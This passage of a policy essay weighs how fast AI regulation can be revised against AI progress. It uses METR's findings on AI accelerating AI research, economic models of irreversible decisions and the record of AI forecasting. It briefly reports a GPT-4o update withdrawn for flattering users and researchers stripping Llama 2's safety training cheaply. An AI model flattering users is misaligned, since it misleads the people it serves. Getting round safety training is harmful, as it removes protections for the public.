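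The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic computes from many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models. The drop might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' are.

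Besides intermediate measures, Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Without those estimates and details, outsiders, including rule-makers, cannot judge whether the acceleration will continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

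The company's public statements were a poor substitute. In August, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but an official reading it would have had little idea how close the company was to that threshold.

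The effect on researchers may be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capabilities depend on both training computation and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes computation for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, then allows for discoveries getting harder and estimates a roughly tenfold increase. Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The similar figures give the estimate some support, but people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and the squaring depends entirely on the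 assumption that labour and computation matter equally.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the evidence strong that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. Davidson separates this from the conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even without more computing power. That would require better models to supply much more research labour, the labour to produce more research despite limited computation for experiments, and the research to produce still better models. METR's findings strongly support the first step but support the second less well, because a doubling of speed without extra computation rules out only the most severe bottlenecks, and a shortage of computation could still slow progress later.

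This seems the right way to read the report, and policymakers can act on the first question before resolving the second. Davidson expects progress to become two to three times faster once AI automates AI research, even if it never accelerates further. A two-year delay in changing a rule would then span as much progress as four to six years at today's pace. A government could not make up for that by forecasting better, because it would in effect be making a long-range forecast every time it revised a rule.

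### Slower effects outside the laboratories

AI's effects on society lag behind benchmark gains, and some of the lag starts inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts models' benchmark scores into METR time horizons at an 80% success rate and compares them with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon implied by OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one implied by Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the benchmarks imply a horizon of almost 27 hours, while the companies' data imply roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

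Naam uses converted scores instead of METR's own measurements, and Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be further ahead. Even if the gap is real, a 33-fold difference is only about five doublings, or 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. That would be just enough time for a fairly quick agency. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would give governments more time.

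The gap probably exists because developers find it easiest to train models on tasks that a computer can mark. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can mark the work, and cautioned that it might not extend to other fields. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful.

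Adoption is slower still. In surveys by the US Census Bureau, the share of American firms using AI rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, doubling about every 16 or 17 months. At that rate, the number of firms covered by a rule on workplace AI would nearly triple during a two-year lag. Adoption may have sped up since, and each firm may be using AI for more things, but a threefold increase is a very different problem from a hundredfold one. Officials responsible for such a rule should mostly ignore the METR time horizon and track how quickly employers are adopting the systems they regulate, and what happens to the workers.

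The figure of 100 is more relevant to the exceptions to slow diffusion, which are misuse by criminals and developers' use of their newest models in their own research. Among the ways to change a rule, only an emergency order reliably takes effect within one 3.6-month doubling. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order requires a finding of imminent risk, so someone would have to recognise the danger while there was still time to stop it.

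## What changes when a decision cannot be undone

An emergency order can stop a company from offering a model, but it cannot repair permanent damage already done. In separate 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and the French economist Claude Henry studied irreversible projects, such as building on a wilderness. They concluded that a decision-maker who expects to learn more later should be more reluctant to start such a project now.

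### The value of waiting for an answer

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument using a piece of land that its owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Land preserved in the first period can still be developed in the second, but development is permanent. Let W be the later benefit of wild land, D the later benefit of developed land, and E the average over all possible outcomes. An owner who relies on averages today can expect max(E[W], E[D]) in the second period. An owner who preserves the land, learns the true benefits and then chooses can expect E[max(W, D)]. The second amount is never less than the first, because the informed owner can pick the better use in every case.

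The difference, E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D]), is the option value of preserving the land. It exists even if the owner does not mind risk, and it is zero if waiting brings no information that could change the choice. Fisher admits that he, like many cost-benefit analysts, ignored it and used averages. People may account for it better than analysts do. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found that subjects behaved much as Henry's theory predicts.

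An example with invented figures shows how much reversibility can matter. A government is deciding whether to permit a new technology that would bring a benefit of 10 this year. Next year it would bring a benefit of 20 if it is safe (probability 0.7) or a loss of 60 if it is harmful (probability 0.3). Everyone learns whether it is safe between the two years, and the calculation ignores discounting.

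| | Permit now | Wait for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The government can withdraw the permit | 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 24 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 |
| The government cannot withdraw the permit | 10 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 = 6 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 |

The government should permit the technology now if it can reverse the decision later, and wait if it cannot. An analyst who ignored what the government could learn by next year would wrongly recommend permitting the technology even when the decision can't be reversed. Next year's average result is a loss of 4, so the analyst would assume that a government that refused now would keep refusing. Permitting now would then look better, by 6 to 0.

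The government should compare this year's benefit of 10 with an expected permanent harm of 0.3 × 60, or 18. The 20 from a safe technology doesn't affect the comparison, because the government gets it next year whether or not it waits. The economist Ben Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in 1983, since only the possible bad news affects whether to wait. With a harm of 60, the government should wait if the probability of harm is above about 17%. With a harm of 6,000, that threshold falls to about 0.17%.

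Many decisions fall between the two rows of the table. If withdrawing the permit would prevent a share r of the later harm, permitting now is worth 6 + 18r, which is more than 14 once r exceeds about 44%. A slower response prevents less of the harm. If the harm built up evenly over the second year, the government would have to stop it within about six and a half months for permitting to be the better choice.

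The value of waiting also depends on how likely it is to produce an answer. Suppose that probability is q, and that the government continues to refuse if there is no answer. Waiting is then worth 14q, which is more than 6 only if q is above 0.43. A government that expects next year's evidence to be as ambiguous as this year's should permit the technology now, even though it cannot revoke the permit.

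### When revision can replace a forecast

In the first row of the table, permitting beats waiting by 10 whatever the probability of harm. The government does not need a forecast, because it will learn whether there is harm and can respond. In the second row, the better choice depends on whether the probability of harm is above 17%, and the government has to estimate that probability before the evidence arrives. Revision can therefore replace prediction only to the extent that the government can reverse its decision.

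Deciding which row applies also requires a long-range forecast. The government has to judge how far the technology will spread, how much people will come to rely on it and whether a future government will be willing to withdraw it. Officials who forgo long-range forecasts because they consider a decision reversible have already assumed answers to these questions.

Sunstein (2010) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only runs forward, so the word "irreversible" does not help much with this judgment. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests a more useful test, which is how far the effects of a decision would fade if everyone left them alone, and how far people could undo them if they tried. Both are matters of degree, and effects sometimes fade more or prove easier to undo than people expected.

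A legal power to reverse a decision is worth little if nobody will use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, cites a warning by Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that decision-makers have a real option only if they have a credible right to act later, their losses in the meantime are limited, and they have a genuine choice when the time comes. In the example, the government should wait if it has full power to withdraw the permit but only a 40% chance of using that power when it should. Permissions, like early rules, are difficult to withdraw.

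### Irreversible costs on both sides

Stricter rules can have permanent costs, although supporters of precaution often use option value to argue for them. The OECD notes that both the benefits at stake and the cost of a policy may be irreversible, especially when people have to buy equipment with only one use. A fishing fleet, for example, has little use outside fishing.

Suppose a government could make AI companies build secure facilities at a cost of 8, which they could never recover. There is a 30% chance that the facilities will be needed, in which case they will prevent a loss of 40 next year. An analyst who ignored the possibility of learning more first would recommend building now, because 8 is less than the expected loss of 12. If the government waits until it knows whether the facilities are needed, the expected cost falls to 2.4, so waiting is better if companies can still build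 in time. If late construction would prevent only half the loss, the expected cost of waiting is 8.4, and the government should make the companies build now.

Delay can also permanently destroy benefits. In the permit example, waiting loses only the first year's benefit of 10, but a developer might go bankrupt during that year, or its engineers might move abroad. If waiting also destroyed more than 57% of the second year's benefits, the government should permit the technology immediately, despite the risk. Even the prospect of stricter law can discourage innovation. Joshua Gans, an economist whose model of AI adoption appears below, cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% once it seemed that product liability might be extended.

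*Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) therefore treats precaution as something to justify case by case, according to whether it is economically efficient given what is irreversible and what people can expect to learn. The 1974 result covers all-or-nothing choices. When a regulator can instead choose how much of an activity to allow, the prospect of better information may justify allowing more now, because the regulator can compensate for a mistake by allowing less later.

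Frequent rule changes can also delay investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that companies can usually delay an investment but cannot get their money back after making it, so they are sensitive to risk. A company that expects the rules to change in two years has a reason to put off buying the equipment that current rules encourage, including safety equipment. Modular rules like Schrepel's would give companies less reason to wait.

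### What models of AI adoption assume about learning

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the argument for waiting to a whole economy. Each industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a disastrous flaw, which would be discovered at a random time. If that happens, industries that have switched suffer damage, and some cannot switch back.

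In the model, an industry should switch once the extra output it would get now exceeds μ × λ × η × loss. Here μ is the probability that there is a flaw, λ is the rate at which a flaw would become apparent, η is the chance that the industry could not switch back, and the loss is the total future cost of being stuck. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so the planner lets industries switch gradually, beginning with those where the damage would be smallest.

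Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a new technology that has a 20% chance of a flaw, which would take 20 years to appear on average. They assume that half of the industries that had adopted the technology could not switch back and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. When the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster progress instead justifies faster adoption.

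These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they are a poor guide to timing. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the planner learns slowly, so the probability of a flaw falls only from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster. The discount rate also has a large effect. They discount the future at 4% a year while the damage grows at 2.6% or 3.8%, so a permanent loss counts as about 71 times its first year's size in the slower case and 500 times in the faster one. They describe the paper as a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it.

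A more robust conclusion is that companies left to themselves adopt AI too quickly, because they ignore some of the harm to other people. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For instance, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* similarly concludes that precaution is unlikely to emerge by itself in a competitive economy.

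In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which a regulator is more likely to discover a harm the more people use AI. The table shows how, in Gans's results, the chance to learn should change adoption in the first of two periods. An optimist is a regulator who would permit AI even without the chance to learn more.

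| How regulators learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From people using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

Suppose a system may be used over two periods that count equally, and the damage if it is harmful is three times the benefit of using it. A regulator that could learn nothing from use would permit the system only if the probability of harm was below one third. If the regulator can learn from use and reverse its decision, then under Gans's assumptions it is justified in permitting the system at any probability up to one half. Some expected loss in the first period is worth accepting because the regulator learns whether the system is harmful and can stop its use in the second.

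Learning by doing also changes the irreversible case in the permit example. Suppose the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of the market that the government opens in the first year, and the government can never reduce that share. Waiting then provides no information and is worth 0. The best choice is to open about 78% of the market, which is worth 6.9, compared with 6 for opening all of it. But if a trial in 5% of the market were certain to detect any harm, it would be worth 13.6. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, likewise finds that the case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible step brings new information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

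The right assumption for AI depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves much the same in use as in the laboratory, as drugs and building materials do, and worse when the harm depends on how people respond. No laboratory test can establish what years of AI tutoring will do to students' motivation. Evaluators can test whether a model finds software vulnerabilities without releasing it to the public, although they may underestimate its ability. Waiting for test results therefore often makes sense for the harms that would be hardest to reverse, such as help with weapons. Regulators will learn more about AI in schools or offices by permitting it and watching closely.

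Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both kinds of learning and recommend that the regulator cap how fast a company can expand a technology, adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems did no significant harm and people learned a great deal from them. That experience is reasonable evidence about the models released since 2023, but much weaker evidence about models with new abilities.

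*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator require a limited test of risky systems and then approve or withdraw them. It treats Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of such a test. If nobody can reverse a release, the scheme becomes a single decision based on whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. That conclusion is too pessimistic for many AI models, because a company can test a model with a few users on its own computers and stop the test before doing anything permanent.

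### Which AI decisions can be reversed

Publishing a model's weights is the least reversible of the common decisions about AI. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them online, and Meta could not recall the copies. People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Later that year, Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, the next model in the series, for less than $200. A developer that discovers a danger after publication can release a safer version, but people can keep using the original.

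Publishing a model's weights can still be right if the model can do little damage, because the permanence then hardly matters and users gain access that no company can later take away. The case for waiting also weakens if other developers are likely to release something equivalent. In the permit example, suppose that refusing permission leaves a chance z that somebody outside the government's control releases an equivalent technology next year. Waiting is then worth 14 − 18z, which is less than 6 once z exceeds 44%. If refusal would gain only a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a government has to ask whether hospitals and software companies could use that time to prepare. The government can revise its general policy on publication much more easily than it can undo a release, because a new rule can still cover the next model.

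A company that runs a model on its own computers and offers access through an API keeps far more control. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered users too much. Governments can also intervene, as in 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. But withdrawing access does not erase the instructions or code that users already have, or stop a competitor from training a model on saved answers. If a model could help somebody make a weapon, one successful user may be enough to cause harm that withdrawing access cannot undo.

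Users also become attached to the models they already use. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, customers complained, and the company restored it for subscribers within days. A regulator trying to withdraw a popular model permanently should expect more resistance than one that refused to allow its release.

An army that delegates decisions to an AI system can take the system out of service in peacetime, but it cannot undo an attack. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Changing the army's procedures afterward could protect only other aircraft. If opposing armies let AI choose targets, a mistake could also provoke retaliation before any person had reviewed it. Even in peacetime, withdrawing AI may be hard once a rival has automated its forces, and an automated army loyal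 to one leader could make that leader's power permanent. Governments should set limits on the use of force before deployment, but they can leave decisions about AI for maintenance or logistics to ordinary reviews.

Critical services such as hospitals and power grids can stop using AI fairly easily at first, while staff still know how to do the work and the old system is still running. After some years, the old system may be gone and the staff out of practice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after AI came into routine use at four Polish clinics, doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might similarly be unable to give up language models even if students learned less. Hospitals and schools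 can keep the option to stop using AI by maintaining a manual alternative and practising with it, though this uses up some of the savings that made AI attractive.

Data-centre construction is mostly irreversible for investors and less so for governments. A company cannot recover the cost of a building full of AI chips if demand disappears. A government can still restrict what the owner computes there or order the site to shut down, and the chips will be obsolete within several years unless somebody replaces them. But the owner will lobby hard against any rule that threatens the investment, and a government has much less control over chips that have left the country. The best time to require monitoring equipment is during construction, when it is cheaper to install and nobody yet depends on the site.

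Reporting duties are the easiest to reverse. A legislature can repeal them, and companies lose little except what they spent on some software and staff time. A leak of confidential information cannot be undone, however, so an agency needs good security before it collects the most sensitive details. The damage from not requiring reports is harder to undo, because an agency in 2030 cannot go back and record how often AI systems failed in 2026.

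## How accurate AI forecasts are at one, three and ten years

A government deciding whether to allow something irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights, has to estimate its effects years ahead. Nobody has a good record of how accurate such estimates are for AI, because few people made precise AI forecasts ten or more years ago. Tests of AI forecasts cover periods from a few weeks to about three years, so the evidence on long-range forecasts comes mostly from other subjects.

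### Ten years and more

For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) collected past exercises in forecasting ten years or more ahead, commissioned a new study of them, and concluded that we can learn very little from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could be read loosely enough to include a chess computer or strictly enough to exclude every machine that existed by then. Some precise forecasts were hard to check because nobody had published the relevant statistic. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident or well calibrated.

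A forecast that looks accurate may have been easy to make. A 1972 forecast put the carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure was about 370, so the forecast was less than 3% off. But the level in 1972 was already about 327, so a forecast of no change would have been only 12% off. The 1972 forecast overestimated the rise by about a quarter. Most old forecasting exercises include no simple forecast, such as one of no change, for comparison.

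Muehlhauser also found that forecasters had little reason to try hard, since the sponsors of even the best-known exercises apparently never checked the results. Hardly any study could show why some forecasters did better than others. It was also unclear whether lessons from old exercises would apply to different questions and better-trained forecasters.

Without systematic records, people argue from famous successes and failures. One AI example is a story Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he recalls predicting "bureaucracies" of AI models for 2022, an early version of what developers now call agent scaffolding. The interview also covers some misses. The story is impressive, but it is famous partly because so much of it came true, and magazines do not interview people about failed predictions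 that have been forgotten.

The best long-range study avoids most of these problems. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997 (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

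The accuracy measure is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with a rule that gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which change occurred. The rule has an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known that share in advance.

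| Horizon | Nuclear weapons: forecasters | Nuclear weapons: simple rule | Borders: forecasters | Borders: simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The forecasters' error grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. Some of the growth only reflects the fact that more changes happen in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder for everyone. The comparison with the simple rule allows for this. On nuclear weapons, the forecasters' error was 44% below the rule's at ten years and still 30% below it at 25. On borders, their advantage shrank from 36% to 12%. (These percentages are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places.)

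Specialists did better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons at every horizon. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired them and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. On borders, specialists were no better. Tetlock and colleagues think this may be because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas secession depends on politics. If so, a government might be able to forecast the construction of chip factories and data centres further ahead than it can forecast how voters or armies will respond to AI.

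The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. If each period carries the same risk f, the risk over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 10% risk over five years becomes 41% over 25 years. Most of those who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more raised it for longer periods, but by less than the formula gives. A legislator told that there is a 2% chance of an accident before a law's next review in two years could easily make the same mistake. Over the law's first twenty years, the chance would be about 18%.

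Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. The forecasts could also be checked against only one course of history. Specialists in nuclear proliferation put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because there was no war, but the same reasoning would have earned them the worse score if there had been one. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have the same problem, since decades without a catastrophe cannot show whether the yearly risk was one in a hundred or one in a million.

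### Three years

An agency revising a compute threshold under the FRONTIER Act would need to look roughly three years ahead. The largest test of forecasts over this period is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions, and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers.

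The participants badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
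| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One surprise of this size would mean little, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Four in the same direction suggest a systematic error. But the four errors are not independent, because the same improvement in language models was behind all of them, so it may be fairer to count them as one very large error.

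The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but they were less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, and across all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate. A government in 2022 would have done better to believe the experts on AI, but it could not have known that optimism would be right in that field.

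Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend method.

This result depends partly on the questions. Many were about rare events, which did not occur, or about slow-moving quantities, and the simple methods predict both well. Assuming no change must have been even less accurate than the participants' forecasts on the AI benchmarks, since the participants expected some improvement. Still, an agency that reviews a rule would be wise to start from the trend and ask anyone who departs from it for a specific reason.

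### One year

At the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through social media and its newsletter. Most were early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were more inclined than most people to predict fast progress. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with what happened.

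| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (finding security flaws) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
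| Americans who call technology the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and only the one for Cybench was far off. Some respondents had not extended the trend in Cybench scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny. This second group was partly forecasting what companies would disclose, which is a problem for any regulator that relies on published results.

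The forecast of annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) was too low by almost half. Respondents expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold, but the survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and the same growth from that figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion. Old data therefore explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold, which few people expected. A government could have avoided the error caused by old data by using more recent figures, without any skill in forecasting.

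AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance to a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% to the same rise for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, during the year.) The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill with much confidence.

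The forecasting error on weapons is still worrying because late rules are least useful against this kind of harm. OpenAI's definition of high risk covered models that could either help experts invent new threats or give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to do the first, and respondents underestimated how soon models would do the second. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake in another study.

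Over one year, forecasters predicted what models can do more accurately than how much AI affects the world. They underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, so a government could not correct for the errors by assuming that effects always arrive sooner, or always later, than people expect. Cotra, who came third in the survey, also underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion, but overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark.

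The contrast partly reflects the available data. Benchmarks have a clear history that forecasters can extend, and Epoch AI suggests collecting similar records of real-world effects. Benchmarks can also overstate capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions follow-up work in which AI agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. A regulator could therefore forecast benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong about whether businesses will find the models useful.

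### A few months

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions about AI every month. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel to forecast the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

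On 8 May, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. At least four fifths of the increase the panel expected by December had happened in 18 days, before the survey closed.

The panel's medians imply that the horizon would double about every seven months. That was METR's estimate for the long-run trend, but more recent data already suggested much faster growth. The panel was also cautious about later years: the median expert expected models to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, but even doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours would get them there in autumn 2027. Given the tournament's results on simple trends, forecasting a slowdown requires good reasons, which the experts may have had.

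People also overestimate near-term progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that early that year there had seemed to be fairly good arguments for expecting models to reach an eight-hour horizon at 50% success by the summer. Progress was faster than in earlier years, but the expected big jump did not come.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how much a forecast depends on measuring current AI capabilities correctly. On 14 January, the longest time horizon METR had published at 50% success was 4 hours and 49 minutes. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In early March, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours.

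The estimate of 12 hours was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If the horizon then doubled every 3.6 months for ten months, it would end the year at about 80 hours. It would end at about 36 hours if it started from the bottom of the interval and about 450 if it started from the top, so forecasters who agreed on the rate of growth could still differ by a factor of more than ten.

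Cotra's two forecasts are not directly comparable with the newer measurements that Kinniment and colleagues published in November, because METR had changed the test by then. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Cotra's March guess was about the kind of software tasks in the earlier set. She had warned in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately, and that these would somewhat change what the test covered.

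Frequent updates to a forecast are useful only if the forecaster weights each new measurement by its precision. One noisy estimate can mislead an official who reacts to every surprising result.

### Benchmarks that wear out

METR had to change its test because the tasks had become almost too easy for models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Other tests become outdated even faster. Cotra made a forecast for FrontierMath in December 2024, when the best score was about 2%. About a week later, when the test was still less than two months old, OpenAI announced a score of about 24%.

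When models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, forecasts become harder to make as well as to score. Scores cannot exceed 100%, and flawed questions may keep the maximum somewhat lower, so steady improvement in the models produces smaller and smaller gains near the top. Forecasters then have to predict how the test will fail as well as how the models will improve. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected SWE-bench Verified scores to reach a ceiling near 90% quickly, but the best model ended the year at about 81%. Ten-year forecasts are harder still, because the right test for the models of 2036 probably doesn't exist yet.

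Changing the test changes the measurements, even when the models stay the same. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while its estimates for two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. This made the trend steeper, so anyone extending it would have forecast faster progress than a month before.

A test that still works can mislead forecasters. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the trend from the easier stretch into the harder one would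 overestimate how fast AI would progress, unless the models were also improving faster by then.

One partial solution is to combine many tests, as Epoch AI does in an index that draws on 37 benchmarks and can add new ones as old ones become too easy. In January 2026 the top score was 154, and Cotra expected 169 by the end of the year. Such an index is better than a single test for following a trend over several years, but its units are abstract, and an official could not tell from a score of 169 what to expect in hospitals or policing.

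The safest approach for lawmakers is probably to describe the dangerous ability in words in the statute and let an agency choose the test. A trigger that names a particular benchmark and score could be useless by its first review. Before the agency switches tests, it should run the old and new ones on the same models, as METR did in January, so that everyone can see how much of any change in results comes from the test.

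### Whom to believe about the long run

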